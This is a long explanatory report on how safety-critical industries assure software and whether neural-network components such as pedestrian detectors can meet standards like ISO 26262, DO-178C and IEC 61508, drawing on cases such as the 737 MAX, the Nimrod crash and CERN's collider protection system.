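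Partial understanding can still be useful in a safety case. Suppose researchers find units in a pedestrian detector that respond to crossing stripes, and the detector's scores fall when they switch those units off. They then have evidence that the detector depends on the stripes, which is a hazard engineers can test for and correct. Finding no such units would be much weaker evidence that the dependence is absent, because it might be spread over parts of the network that nobody understands. Current interpretability work is therefore better at finding hazards in a detector than at ruling them out.

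### Why product evidence needs a good process

If engineers cannot analyse the function, they have to rely more on tests, and test results are only as trustworthy as the people and procedures that produced them. Habli and colleagues therefore combine process-based and product-based arguments. In the missile example, they attach a process-based argument to each item of evidence. The argument for the tests addresses whether the testers were qualified and independent of the designers, whether the tests covered every safety requirement, and whether the team ran them on the final code and the intended computer. The mathematical analysis needs similar support, because people make mistakes in proofs and the model they analyse may not match the software.

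Under a conventional standard, the integrity level determines which activities the developers must carry out. Habli and colleagues would instead have the product-based argument determine those activities, so that the most rigorous work goes into the evidence the argument depends on most. Regulators would then have a harder job, because they would have to find flaws in an argument instead of auditing compliance with a list.

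British nuclear regulation also combines process and product evidence, in what engineers call the "two-legged" approach. Under the official principles that Guerra and Sheridan quote, the supplier must demonstrate "production excellence", which covers good design practice, quality assurance and tests of every function. A team independent of the supplier then examines the finished software, the way the supplier made it and the test programme. The owner must compensate for any weakness found in production with measures aimed at that weakness. Each leg contains evidence about both process and product.

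Guerra and Sheridan argue that even modest systems, such as those that may fail once in 10 or 100 demands, need both process-based and product-based arguments. They compare two kinds of digital measuring instrument whose makers cannot supply proper development records. In the first case, the maker worked in a disciplined way 20 years ago, but the documents have since disappeared or the staff have left. Assessors can make up for the missing records with tests, analysis of the code and records of faults in the field. In the second case, the maker worked haphazardly and did not track versions. Tests and analysis may then be worth little, because nobody can tell which version they apply to.

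These are composite examples from consultancy work, so they do not measure how much the combination improves safety. Guerra and Sheridan's consultancy, Adelard, also helped to develop the product-based approach. But the point about versions is hard to dispute, and it applies especially to neural networks. Every time a team retrains a detector, it gets different weights, often in a file of the same size and format, and earlier results do not automatically hold for the new weights.

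The ordinary code around the network can introduce the same error. Bloomfield and colleagues analysed YOLO, a widely used open-source vision program, and found many places where it did not validate data it received. They warn that it could therefore load wrong but plausible weights. Every test result might then be accurate but describe a different network from the one running in the car. A conventional remedy is to check the loaded file against a stored fingerprint of the approved weights, and reviewers can assess that code in the conventional way.

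Machine learning adds the process requirement that test images be kept out of training. A detector that has trained on them can do well by memorising them, and 12 misses in 20,000 would then be weak evidence of how it will perform on a new street. Paul and colleagues go further and require that developing the network and checking it for certification be separate activities that share no data. Verifying this separation requires records of who had access to which images and when, because test results alone cannot show it.

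### A product argument for CERN's collider

One published example of a detailed product-based argument concerns the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. The collider circulates particle beams around a 27-kilometre ring. Each beam has about as much energy as an aircraft carrier moving at 12 knots, so a stray beam can wreck the machine. A protection system uses some 4,000 monitors to detect lost particles and must divert the beams into a block of graphite within 400 millionths of a second.

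In *Assessing the Usefulness of Assurance Cases*, Viger, Joyce and colleagues wrote an argument that CERN's protection system protects the collider. CERN's engineers had built the system over ten years with little specific guidance to comply with, so the argument had to be based on the design. It contains 506 elements, including claims, evidence and 105 doubts. The doubts come from the method, eliminative argumentation, in which the writers record reasons why a claim might be false and then try to rule them out.

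For example, one claim is that a request to remove the beams will reach the equipment that diverts them within 100 millionths of a second. A recorded doubt is that damage to the signal loop might block the request. The design addresses this by having the loop carry a continuous 10 MHz signal for as long as the beams are allowed to circulate. A broken cable stops the signal, which the equipment treats as a request to remove the beams.

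Joyce, Millet and colleagues (2023), in *CERN LHC Machine Protection Assurance Case Argument*, explicitly present their product-based argument as an alternative to a process-based one, which they say someone could write with little or no understanding of the design. Their argument still depends partly on process, because much of its evidence consists of CERN documents describing the design, and those are good evidence only if CERN built and maintained the system as described.

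The work took about 92 working days, a small effort compared with the roughly $200 million cost of the protection system. Three senior CERN experts then reviewed it, confirming 10 doubts that the public documents did not resolve and finding 6 more doubts that the writers had missed or misclassified. Joyce and colleagues report gaps in the documentation but no previously unknown vulnerability. This is a mild test of the method, since the collider had been running for years and its engineers already understood it well. Most of the writers also worked for a company that specialises in such arguments.

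The writers could answer the doubt about the cable by pointing to a mechanism and explaining why it fails safely. A similar argument for a neural network that detects pedestrians would soon reach the doubt "unless the person is in a wheelchair". No part of the network is dedicated to recognising wheelchairs, so engineers cannot explain why it will detect that person. They can only report how often it has done so, or add something outside the network that they can explain, such as the programmed lidar brake.

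### The Overarching Properties

Aviation specialists have tried to state what any product-based argument must establish, whatever the technology. Their work began with a workshop sponsored by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in 2015 and led to three "Overarching Properties". Holloway (2019), in *Understanding the Overarching Properties*, explains them:

- **Intent:** the written record of what the product should do is correct and complete, compared with what the people responsible for it want, including what safety requires.
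- **Correctness:** the product does what that record requires, in all foreseeable operating conditions.
- **Innocuity:** any part of the product that the record does not require has no unacceptable effect on safety.

The radar program that ignored a parked fire engine had correctness but not intent, because its code met a bad requirement. A detector that relies on the stripes at a crossing may lack innocuity, because nobody asked for that behaviour.

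Holloway, who works at NASA, uses a thought experiment to separate the three properties from the evidence for them. If an infallible oracle confirmed that a landing system had all three, a regulator could approve it without knowing who built it or how. No such oracle exists, so regulators still need insight into the process. Although the properties describe only the product, developers who want to demonstrate them must therefore define a process, follow it and control versions. Daw and Holloway's *From Skepticism to Understanding* gives developers a wider choice, allowing them to show correctness either from the finished product or by following a process that systematically ensures it.

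Paul and colleagues applied the properties to their runway network, which they assigned to the strictest aviation level for research purposes. Innocuity was the hardest property to apply. In conventional software, a reviewer can look for code that isn't needed to meet any requirement and check that it does no harm. A network has no such separable pieces, so Paul and colleagues instead list the ways the network could contribute to a hazard and demand that each one be addressed by a requirement on the network or on the equipment after it. If the list is complete, no part of the network can have an unacceptable effect. They acknowledge that completeness is hard to prove for such systems.

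One item on the list was that the network might give a wrong answer for an ordinary image unlike any in its training data. No requirement on the network could prevent this. Their design therefore has three cameras, each with its own network, and the flight management system announces a failure if all three results disagree. This protects the aircraft when the networks make different mistakes, but if two made the same mistake, their results would agree and the system would not announce a failure.

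Another item was that small changes in the image might disrupt the result. The corresponding requirement is that the training data must include every known variation of this kind except deliberate attacks. It specifies what the developers must do, whereas a requirement on conventional software would specify how the program must respond to such changes. Fulfilling the training-data requirement is therefore evidence about the process, and the behaviour of the trained network still needs its own evidence.

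Checking an argument against the properties can also show that it is incomplete. Daw and Holloway describe a network that monitors the health of a backup battery in an aircraft. Its developers established innocuity, meaning that the monitor would do no harm, but their data were not representative enough to fully demonstrate intent or correctness, so they had less reason to think it would work. That may be tolerable for a device whose failure has only minor consequences, but not for a pedestrian detector on which the brakes depend, because its failure to work is itself the hazard.

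## How good is the evidence behind conventional software assurance?

Anyone who demands that a pedestrian detector be as well assured as conventional software assumes that conventional assurance works. The standards are based on the premise that stricter development makes software fail less often, so that a program written to SIL 4 or DAL A is safer than the same program written to a lower level. In *Software Safety*, McDermid (2001) looked for evidence of this. Habli and colleagues quote his finding that "the evidence does not support" the premise, which seems at least questionable. McDermid acknowledged that his assessment was not conclusive.

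Each standard has tables that prescribe techniques for each safety integrity level. Redmill points out in *Understanding the Use, Misuse and Abuse of Safety Integrity Levels* that these tables are "the result of value judgements" about what would make it reasonable to claim that a level has been met. Even a team that follows the tables carefully may miss the level.

The standards he compares base their levels on different things. In IEC 61508, the level depends on how much risk the function has to remove. In the car industry's 1994 MISRA guidelines, it depends on how well the people in the car could still control the car after a failure. A British defence standard from 1996 uses the severity of the accident and, for a backup function, also how often the first function fails. The same brake might therefore get a different level and different prescribed methods under each standard.

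Experienced engineers made these judgements, and they may well be right. But data that could confirm them is scarce.

### A disputed comparison of two levels

Two years after McDermid's paper, *Software Static Code Analysis Lessons Learned* (German, 2003) directly compared software at levels A and B of DO-178B. Analysts had used static analysis, which means studying code without running it, to examine software from military aircraft, including engine controls and anti-skid brakes. DO-178B requires more exhaustive testing at level A than at level B, but German reports no discernible difference between the two levels in the number of anomalies found. About 1% of the anomalies had safety implications.

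Daniels (2019) disputes this conclusion in *Thorough Test Suite?*, a message to a mailing list of safety engineers. In about 1996, he led one of the teams that did the analysis of software for the C-130J transport aircraft. Most of the code had not yet been through the checks that DO-178B requires, so the comparison could not show whether those checks work. The anomalies also ranged from potentially catastrophic defects to spelling mistakes in documents.

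The worst program had 500 anomalies per 1,000 lines. Its supplier had never developed safety-critical software and had used a single contractor to write it. The official who reviewed the program for certification rejected it, and another company supplied a replacement.

Daniels was writing from memory more than 20 years later and acknowledges that some of the software may have been fully verified. Even so, his account removes most of the comparison's value. It also gives one example of certification keeping bad software out of an aircraft.

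Better data would be hard to get even if companies cooperated. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini explain in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) that safety-critical software should be so good that final checks find no faults and it never fails in service. Researchers therefore cannot judge a standard by counting the faults or failures it prevents. Weaver, McDermid and Kelly add in *Software Safety Arguments* that investigators struggle to detect software failures in accidents, and that companies treat failure data as commercially sensitive.

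### The record of airliner software

The best evidence for conventional assurance is that airliners rarely crash. When Rushby reviewed the record in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (2015), investigators had traced some serious airliner incidents to faulty requirements but none to faulty software. *Does SIL Live up to Expectations?*, a 2019 paper on railway signalling, cites Shooman's analysis of US aviation databases, which suggests that software whose failure could contribute to a catastrophe fails less than once in 10 million hours. The paper adds that such studies are hard to find.

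The target for DAL A is 100 times stricter, at one failure in a billion hours. Suppose that 1,000 airliners each fly 3,000 hours a year, which adds up to 30 million hours in a decade. Software that failed once in 10 million hours would fail about three times in that decade, so a decade without failures would be good evidence that the software was more reliable than that. But software that failed once in 100 million hours, ten times worse than the DAL A target, would still have about a 74% chance of no failures in that decade. The record can therefore show that airliner software is very reliable without showing that it meets its target.

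Software with a good record can still contain faults. Ladkin (2005) reports that he, McDermid and two other specialists agreed that good practice leaves less than one defect per 1,000 lines of delivered code. A program of 100,000 lines could therefore still contain dozens of defects.

Graydon and Holloway, in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, are not convinced that the historical record shows the standard works. Careful developers might both follow the standard and write good software, in which case their care could explain the record. Some participants at a workshop Graydon and Holloway organised in 2014 thought the best teams would keep building acceptably safe software without the standards. Nobody has measured how closely compliance correlates with safety, and doing so would be difficult because the standards have changed and some assessors may be more lenient than others.

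Graydon and Holloway also describe several ways in which a standard might work:

- It makes developers and assessors more likely to catch dangerous mistakes before the system enters service.
- It prevents particular mistakes that caused earlier accidents.
- It teaches developers good practice, or keeps incompetent companies out of the industry.
- It gives certifiers the power to insist on a safer design.

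For neural networks, it matters a great deal which of these explains the record. If DO-178C works mainly by keeping out incompetent companies and strengthening certifiers, a standard for networks could keep most of the benefit while asking for different technical evidence. If it works because reviewers trace the code to its requirements, networks would lose that benefit. Rushby (2016) writes in workshop slides that "we don't really know why DO-178B worked", which makes it hard to predict what will happen as aircraft and development methods change.

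### The unstated argument in DO-178C

DO-178C sets 71 objectives for the most critical software, but as Rushby notes, it does not explicitly explain why meeting them is enough. Holloway and Graydon (2018), in *Explicate ’78*, a NASA project for the FAA, reconstructed the missing argument from the text of the standard. In simplified form, their argument for level D, the least demanding level with any objectives, runs as follows:

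1. A separate safety assessment of the aircraft produces requirements for the software that include everything needed for safety.
2. The developers turn these into more detailed software requirements without losing or distorting anything important.
3. The finished code satisfies the detailed requirements.
4. The software is therefore correct and, because of the first step, acceptably safe.

A supporting argument about planning, version control and quality assurance gives reasons to trust the evidence. The stricter levels add objectives and more independent checking.

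In the reconstruction, much depends on the first step, the safety assessment, which happens outside the standard. If the assessment overlooks a hazard, developers can meet every objective and correctly implement a dangerous requirement. The assessment also sets the software level, so if it wrongly assigns level D to software that could cause a crash, critical errors are more likely to remain in the software. Holloway and Graydon found no objective in the standard that directly requires developers to show that their software requirements are complete.

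They also found that the reasons for many objectives are missing. The committee that wrote DO-178C broadly agreed that nearly all the objectives were needed, but its members agreed much less about why, and less still about which levels each objective should apply to. For example, at level C, but not at level D, developers have to show that the detailed requirements are verifiable. The disagreement among the people who wrote the standard supports Redmill's point about value judgements.

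Some objectives have a plausible rationale. Rushby suggests that checking whether requirements are verifiable increases confidence that reviewers can compare them properly with the requirements for the whole system, though it does not show that they are right. Holloway and Graydon deliberately avoided guessing at such rationales, so their reconstruction gives only a trivial reason where the standard gives none. They consider the main argument generally adequate in the abstract, but say that assessing the supporting arguments requires the details of a particular product.

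### The Boeing 737 MAX

The crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners in October 2018 and March 2019, which killed 346 people, show what can happen when the first step fails. Boeing had added a function called MCAS to the flight-control software to push the nose down when the wings met the air at too steep an angle. Each aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS used only one at a time. On both flights that sensor gave a false high reading, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it.

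MCAS met its requirements, which allowed it to act on one sensor and to act again after the pilots had corrected it. Boeing's safety assessment assumed that pilots would recognise and counter an unwanted activation within seconds, and it rated such an event in normal flight as "major", two grades below "catastrophic".

Checking the code against these requirements could not have revealed the danger, because the requirements themselves specified reliance on one sensor. A stricter software level would only have made it more certain that the code met them. Rating the hazard as catastrophic could have prevented the crashes, because certification practice does not accept a design in which a single failure can cause a catastrophe.

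The 737 MAX also had a fault that verification should have caught. Boeing's requirements included a warning on every aircraft when the two sensors disagreed, but the display software showed it only on aircraft with an optional angle indicator. Boeing found the mismatch in 2017, after deliveries had begun, and later said the mismatch did not affect safety. Conventional assurance can therefore also miss a difference between the software and its requirements.

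Car standards have a different scope. Graydon and Holloway note that ISO 26262 includes its own process for assessing hazards, but only for failures of individual electrical and electronic items. The process would cover a faulty stability control system but not the decision whether to fit one, which might matter more for safety.

A pedestrian detector's requirements can be unsafe whether the detector is learned or conventional. If the requirement is to brake for people on marked crossings, a car that meets it perfectly may still hit someone crossing elsewhere. The people who write the requirement have to notice this in either case.

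### Do safety cases have better evidence?

A safety case can include an argument that the requirements themselves are safe, which critics can then challenge. But the evidence that safety cases improve safety is no stronger than the evidence for process standards, and one prominent safety case failed badly.

In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people aboard. Its recent safety case had been a chance to find the design flaws behind the fire, which allowed fuel to reach a hot-air duct. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, reported in 2009 that the safety case was full of errors and had missed the main dangers. The people responsible had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for over 30 years, so preparing the safety case became a paperwork exercise.

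Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in 2011 that safety cases encourage this kind of failure. People who have to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it is not, a tendency known as confirmation bias. She wanted analysts to look for ways the system could cause harm. Habli and colleagues, in their review of research on safety cases, report her view that safety cases may have negative effects even apart from their cost.

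Habli and colleagues, who develop safety case methods themselves, reject some of the criticisms for resting on false premises, such as the idea that engineers write a safety case only at the end of development. In 2000, engineers already had guidance to make it part of development from the start. But Habli and colleagues accept that confirmation bias is a credible risk.

Defenders can also point out that Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases, but make them shorter and have people who know the system write them. He proposed calling them "risk cases" to keep attention on the dangers. The eliminative method used for CERN's collider addresses the bias more directly, although the people using it still missed some doubts.

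Process standards can suffer from the same bias, since an auditor who expects a good company to comply may accept weak records. The Nimrod's long service also reassured people much as the airliner record does, although the airliner record covers far more flying and many types of aircraft.

Studies have not settled whether safety cases help. In the main study, Rinehart and colleagues (2017) identified seven claims that supporters make, including that safety cases are more comprehensive than conventional methods alone and make certification more efficient. The study's interviews can show what practitioners believe but not whether they are right. Habli and colleagues note that practitioners often view safety cases positively, but that at worst, writing one might only make engineers think it was valuable.

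In 2020, Graydon turned the claims into more testable hypotheses, such as that one form of argument gives certifiers more of a particular benefit than another form does. Habli and colleagues object that these hypotheses leave out the type of system and the circumstances of its development. A controlled experiment would also require a company to assure the same system twice, which managers are unlikely to pay for. Habli and colleagues propose observing how engineers use safety cases and comparing rival explanations of what the work achieves, including the explanation that it does harm.

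They call the evidence for the value of safety cases "poor", but add that most other safety activities have not been shown to work either. No one has the data to say whether a safety case improves safety more than complying with a detailed industry-specific standard does.

### What "as well assured as conventional software" can mean

Nobody has demonstrated the failure rate of conventional software at the strictest levels before it entered service, so a regulator cannot sensibly ask a carmaker to show that a network matches it. Asking the carmaker to meet the same list of objectives is also unsatisfactory, because nobody knows which objectives make software safe. It is more useful to compare the evidence for each claim separately, as in this example for a car's brakes.

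| Claim | Conventional program that commands the brakes | Learned pedestrian detector |
|---|---|---|
| The requirements are safe | Hazard analysis of the whole car | The same analysis, equally rigorous |
| The finished component meets them | Reviews that trace code to requirements, and tests | Other evidence that gives similar confidence |
| The evidence is trustworthy | Competent staff, independent checks, version control | The same, with controls on the data as well |
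| Similar components have been safe in service | Records from earlier brake programs, if the new one is similar enough | Records from similar detectors in similar conditions, if any exist |

The carmaker has no excuse for doing less on the first and third claims, because neither depends on reading the network's weights. The second claim is much harder to support, because the detector has no complete specification and reviewers cannot trace its behaviour to particular weights.

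The second claim needs just as much evidence even though the evidence for process standards is weak. If a carmaker argues that nobody has proved DO-178C works either, a regulator can answer that airliner software has decades of good service and code that reviewers can read, while a new detector has neither. But the regulator should not reject the detector merely because its developers cannot prove that their process produces a particular failure rate, since developers of airliner software cannot prove that either.

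## Which requirements of the existing software standards can a neural network meet?

When a carmaker develops a pedestrian detector under ISO 26262, many of the requirements apply unchanged, but others have nothing to apply to. This depends mostly on whether a requirement concerns the code that runs the network or the function that training has stored in the weights.

### The code that runs the network

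Ordinary code on the car's computer resizes the camera image, loads the network's weights, multiplies and adds, and compares the final score with a threshold. People write this code, and its specification is complete because the network's arithmetic is fully defined. Engineers can review the code line by line, trace it to its requirements and check its results against an independent calculation. Its bugs are ordinary programming errors, such as swapping the red and blue channels of the image.

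*Railway Applications*, an April 2026 draft amendment to the European standard for railway software, treats building the model and programming the training algorithm as conventional software engineering. If the function has a safety integrity level (SIL), developers must follow the standard's requirements for both tasks. ISO and IEC made a similar distinction when they reviewed each technique in the software part of IEC 61508 for a 2024 technical report, reprinted in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Coding standards, for example, apply to the libraries that do the arithmetic but are "very difficult" to apply to trained models.

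The maximum running time is easier to assure for a neural network than for most programs. A network usually performs the same multiplications for every image, so engineers can work out the maximum without tracing thousands of possible paths through the code.

Developers train the network on large computers and then convert it for the smaller one in the vehicle, often by rounding the weights. This extra step needs care because differences between the two environments can introduce subtle discrepancies, as Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer warn in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. For example, a pedestrian who scored 0.501 against a threshold of 0.5 might score 0.499 after rounding, and the car would no longer detect them. Engineers can look for such discrepancies by running the same images through both versions of the network.

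All this work can show that the car computes the function the developers trained. Whether that function finds pedestrians is a separate matter.

### Missing specifications and unreadable weights

Salay and Czarnecki identify two obstacles to assuring the learned function, one of which is the lack of a complete specification. Verification compares a component with a statement of what it should do. Fitting the training images is no substitute for this comparison, because training adjusts the weights to produce that fit.

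The other obstacle is that people cannot read the implementation. This rules out inspections and walk-throughs, in which colleagues go through the code together. It also hampers automated analysis, because someone has to understand the implementation to interpret the results.

Lacking a specification and being unreadable are separate problems, and a component can have just one of them. A short decision tree fitted to data may have no specification, but people can read it. Salay and Czarnecki point out that reviewers could find bad logic in a readable pedestrian detector even without a specification, since everyone is an expert at recognising pedestrians. A network trained to imitate an existing calculation has that calculation as its specification, but its weights are unreadable. A neural network that detects pedestrians has both problems.

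Tools that explain a network's decisions help only if the explanation reflects what the network computed. Some tools are instead trained to give the reasons a person might give, such as "it has two legs". Salay and Czarnecki reject these explanations as evidence because the network may have relied on something else.

### How much of ISO 26262 survives

Part 6 of ISO 26262 covers software, and Salay and Czarnecki count 83 methods in its 2011 edition: 32 good practices for notation, design and coding; 15 verification methods, such as inspections; 26 testing methods; and 10 ways of detecting and handling errors while the software runs. How strongly the standard recommends each method depends on the ASIL.

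To measure the effect of each obstacle, they judged which verification and testing methods would still be applicable and calculated a score for each ASIL:

S(a) = sum of C(m) × R(m, a) ÷ sum of R(m, a)

Both sums run over all the methods m of one type. R(m, a) is 1 if the standard recommends the method at level a and 2 if it highly recommends it. C(m) is 1 if the method is still applicable and 0 otherwise. Suppose there were only three verification methods: a recommended walk-through, a highly recommended inspection and a highly recommended simulation. If only the simulation were still applicable because people could not read the component, the score would be 2 ÷ (1 + 2 + 2), or 0.4.

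The scores below are averages over the four ASILs, which hardly differed.

| Component | Verification | Testing |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but a readable implementation | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| A specification, but an unreadable implementation | 0.26 | 0.97 |

Without a specification, about half the methods of each type can still be used. Three quarters of the verification methods can't be used on a neural network because people can't read its weights. This barely affects testing, because a tester only needs to know the right answer.

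The pedestrian detector has both a missing specification and unreadable weights, and no score covers that combination. If a method works for such a component exactly when it works for components with each problem alone, the two rows still set limits. At most 0.26 of verification remains usable, and possibly none. For testing, the missing specification removes 0.48 and the unreadable weights remove 0.03, so between 0.49 and 0.52 remains usable.

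These figures measure how much of the standard's list remains, not how much safety remains. The formula gives two highly recommended methods the same weight even if one finds ten times as many faults, and nobody has the data to correct for that. Two researchers also chose the values of C by judgement. But the gap between the two testing scores, 0.52 and 0.97, is too large to depend on a few disputed judgements, and it suggests that a specification would help more in testing a network than readable weights would.

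### Partial specifications

For requirements that pass their decision gate, Salay and Czarnecki propose replacing the complete specification with two documents. One contains the strongest partial specification engineers can write, and the other sets requirements for the data.

A partial specification is a constraint that every input and its output must satisfy, even though it does not settle every output. One useful kind is an invariant, a change to the input that should leave the output the same. For a detector F that answers "yes" or "no" to an image I, their example is:

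F(moveRight(I)) = F(I), for every image I

Here moveRight shifts the contents of the image one pixel to the right. The invariant applies even to images that nobody has collected. A test program can check it on an image without anyone labelling pedestrians, by shifting the image and comparing the network's outputs for the two versions.

Taken literally, this invariant is too strong. In an image 1,920 pixels wide, 1,920 one-pixel shifts move everything out of the picture, so the detector would have to give the same answer for a pedestrian as for a blank image. Engineers need to add a precondition, such as "provided the whole pedestrian stays in the picture". Human labels show where the pedestrian is during testing, but on the road only the detector could supply that information, so the car cannot independently check the precondition.

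The invariant is also too weak to establish safety. It can expose inconsistent answers, but a detector that always answers "no", even when that is wrong, satisfies it.

Salay and Czarnecki suggest using a partial specification to choose the type of network. For the invariant that an object's classification should not depend on its position in an image, they recommend convolutional networks because these apply the same small filters at every position. But Azulay and Weiss (2019), in *Why Do Deep Convolutional Networks Generalize So Poorly to Small Image Transformations?*, found that shifting an object by a single pixel could change how common convolutional networks classified it. A network whose design should satisfy an invariant therefore still needs to be tested against it.

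The data requirements are meant to cover what the partial specification leaves open. The images must represent the whole range of inputs, with more examples of the riskier ones. Suppose a carmaker distinguishes four kinds of lighting, five kinds of pedestrian and three degrees of concealment, which gives 60 combinations. A collection of 20,000 ordinary street images might include only two wheelchair users half hidden at night. The carmaker could require at least 300 images of every combination, and more where missing a pedestrian would be most dangerous. Engineers can check whether the collection meets this requirement, but not, in the same way, whether the carmaker chose the right categories.

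Many conventional ways of choosing tests work again once these documents exist. Testers can divide inputs into classes that should get similar treatment, try values at the edges of each class, and guess where errors are likely. They can also apply the 10 methods of detecting and handling errors, although some, such as checking whether an output is plausible, work only for what the partial specification covers.

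Unreadable weights are harder to remedy. Salay and Czarnecki would require developers to choose the most readable type of model that can do the job, and to justify any less readable choice in the safety case. The most readable model that can recognise pedestrians in camera images may still be a large neural network.

### Traceability in DO-178C

Aviation developers face similar obstacles. Under DO-178C, developers of critical software trace each requirement through the detailed design to the code to check that none is missing. They also trace the code back to find any parts that serve no requirement and might do something unexpected.

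The requirement that a programmed brake engage when an obstacle lies inside the stopping distance might be traced to a dozen lines of code, but a network's requirement to detect people in wheelchairs can't be traced to particular weights. Developers could link the requirement to the whole file of weights, but they would have to do the same for every other requirement, and a reviewer would learn nothing from the links. In *The Missing Link to Safe AI Homologation*, Locherer, Kordovan and colleagues (2026) likewise report that the lack of a specification breaks traceability, and that the problem is worse because one behaviour can't be separated from the rest.

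Developers can still trace a requirement about wheelchairs to the images that contain them and to the tests that use those images. This shows that the team addressed the requirement, but not where or how the network implements it.

### Why a few tests can cover all the code

DO-178C also requires structural coverage, a measure of how much of the code the tests have run. At DAL C, the tests must run every statement. At DAL B, they must also produce both outcomes of every decision, and at DAL A, they must also show that each condition in a decision can change the decision's outcome by itself. Code that the tests never reach may indicate a missing test, a missing requirement or a function that should not be there.

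The following network has only two hidden units. It is meant to brake for any obstacle less than 20 metres away. The first unit passes on 20 minus the distance, the second passes on 8 minus the distance, and each passes on zero if its result is negative:

unit 1 = max(0, 20 − distance)

unit 2 = max(0, 8 − distance)

score = unit 1 − 4 × unit 2

The car brakes if the score is above zero.

| Distance (metres) | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Score | Does it brake? | Should it brake? |
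|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No | No |
| 7 | 13 | 1 | 9 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | 17 | 5 | −3 | No | Yes |

Suppose a tester tries only 30 metres and 7 metres. The network passes both tests, but the car will not brake for anything 4 metres away or nearer. The tests miss this fault even though they run every line of code, make each unit output zero in one test and a positive value in the other, and produce both final decisions. Because no decision here combines several conditions, they also achieve the coverage required at DAL A.

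Full coverage does not prove a conventional program correct either. But a programmer who wanted the car to behave differently at short distances would normally write a separate branch, such as "if the distance is 4 metres or less", and the coverage measurement would show if no test had run that branch. In the network, the fault comes from the values of the weights, and the tests have already run all the code that produces it.

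Testing extreme values, another conventional technique, would have caught this fault, since testers would have tried an obstacle at zero metres. This works because distance has an obvious minimum, whereas a camera image has no obvious extreme that would reveal a problem with wheelchairs.

Bezzecchi and colleagues say that a single test can achieve 100% coverage of a large network because every unit is used for every input. In the text that the Bureau of Indian Standards adopted, ISO and IEC still consider structural coverage applicable to the libraries and the code that describes the model, but less informative there than for traditional code. They also say that covering the possible inputs may be difficult.

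### Neuron coverage as a substitute

Researchers have tried to measure coverage of the network itself. *DeepXplore* (Pei et al., 2017) introduced "neuron coverage", the share of units whose output exceeds a chosen threshold in at least one test. The idea is that a unit that no test has activated may cause behaviour that no test has examined. In the two-unit network, with a threshold of zero, the test at 7 metres alone gives 100% neuron coverage, but the fault remains.

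Full neuron coverage is not necessarily a good target for testing, even though it is harder to reach in a larger network. Harel-Canada and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, changed methods for generating difficult test images so that they also increased neuron coverage. The resulting tests found fewer defects, looked less natural, and pushed the networks' answers towards particular classes.

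In the same year, Yan and colleagues compared tests designed to raise coverage with tests that used the slope of the network's error to find damaging changes to an image. The coverage-based tests found fewer defects and were less useful for making networks robust. Yang and colleagues (2022) confirmed this with a larger network and more detailed images in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*.

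Most of these experiments used artificially altered images, so they are weaker evidence about tests collected on real streets. They also do not show that low coverage is harmless, because a test set that leaves half the units inactive may well lack variety. Yuan and colleagues (2023) proposed a newer measure, based on how the outputs of whole layers vary, that follows the diversity of a test set more closely. But even a diverse test set may not include the situations in which the detector fails. A carmaker can use these measures to look for gaps in its tests, but it has no good reason to treat a high score as equivalent to structural coverage under DO-178C.

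### Certification at low criticality

DO-178C requires much less scrutiny of a program's internals at DAL D, the level for software whose failure has only minor consequences. Developers test the finished program against its software requirements, but they do not have to trace it through a detailed design or measure structural coverage. The standard has 26 objectives at DAL D and 62 at DAL C.

In *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2021), Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel concluded that a low-criticality system with a learned component could meet every objective of the aviation standards if its developers followed certain rules, such as freezing the network before release. The obstacles at higher criticality levels were those already described: engineers could not trace or explain the trained model, and the usual coverage measures gave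 them too little information.

In a 2023 follow-up, *Runway Sign Classifier*, Dmitriev and colleagues used two dissimilar networks to raise an airport sign reader from DAL D to DAL C. Aviation practice allows designers to build a function from two independent parts that each meet the next lower level. This works around the missing traceability and coverage without supplying them, and it makes the argument depend on the networks failing independently.

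The US Federal Aviation Administration has since agreed a way to certify a network at DAL D. Collins Aerospace wanted to use a small one to recommend cruising altitudes to pilots. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, describe the evidence it submitted:

- the network's design, intended use and operating conditions
- the training data and how the company collected it
- the training procedure and tools
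- test results against the requirements for accuracy and reliability

The FAA did not relax its requirements because the network was only one part of a larger system. But the network's function made it easier to assure, because the pilot decides whether to follow the recommendation and the network replaces a slower conventional calculation. Engineers can compare the network's answers with those of the calculation, which puts it in the row of Salay and Czarnecki's table where 97% of testing still applies. The approval is evidence that a network can satisfy existing aviation rules, but only weak evidence that a pedestrian detector could, because there is no conventional calculation to check the detector against and a pedestrian it misses can die.

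EASA initially excludes learned components from the two strictest levels, A and B, and accepts only those that finish learning before they enter service. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) reviewed whether the aerospace standards suit machine learning, in preparation for a new standard. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, it concluded that traditional methods could not provide enough confidence on their own.

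### Does IEC 61508 ban artificial intelligence?

Engineers in other industries often say that IEC 61508 rules out AI altogether. *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post by the chipmaker Analog Devices, says the standard's guidance is that AI is not recommended above SIL 1. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act on the Sustainability* (2022) goes further and describes AI as "previously forbidden" in the industry concerned.

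This reading is based on a narrower entry, "Artificial intelligence - fault correction", in a table of techniques for designing software architecture. IEC (1997), a draft from shortly before the first edition, gave no recommendation for or against the technique at SIL 1 and rated it "not recommended" at SILs 2 to 4. The entry has the same title in the 2010 edition.

In describing the technique, IEC (2000) refers to systems that forecast and correct faults during operation, using rules that developers might derive directly from the specification. It cites two works, from 1986 and 1989, one of which is a textbook on expert systems, which apply rules written by people. A frozen pedestrian detector does not correct faults and has no such rules. The next entry, for software that rearranges itself after a failure, has the same ratings. The committee may therefore have worried more about systems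 that change during operation than about AI as such.

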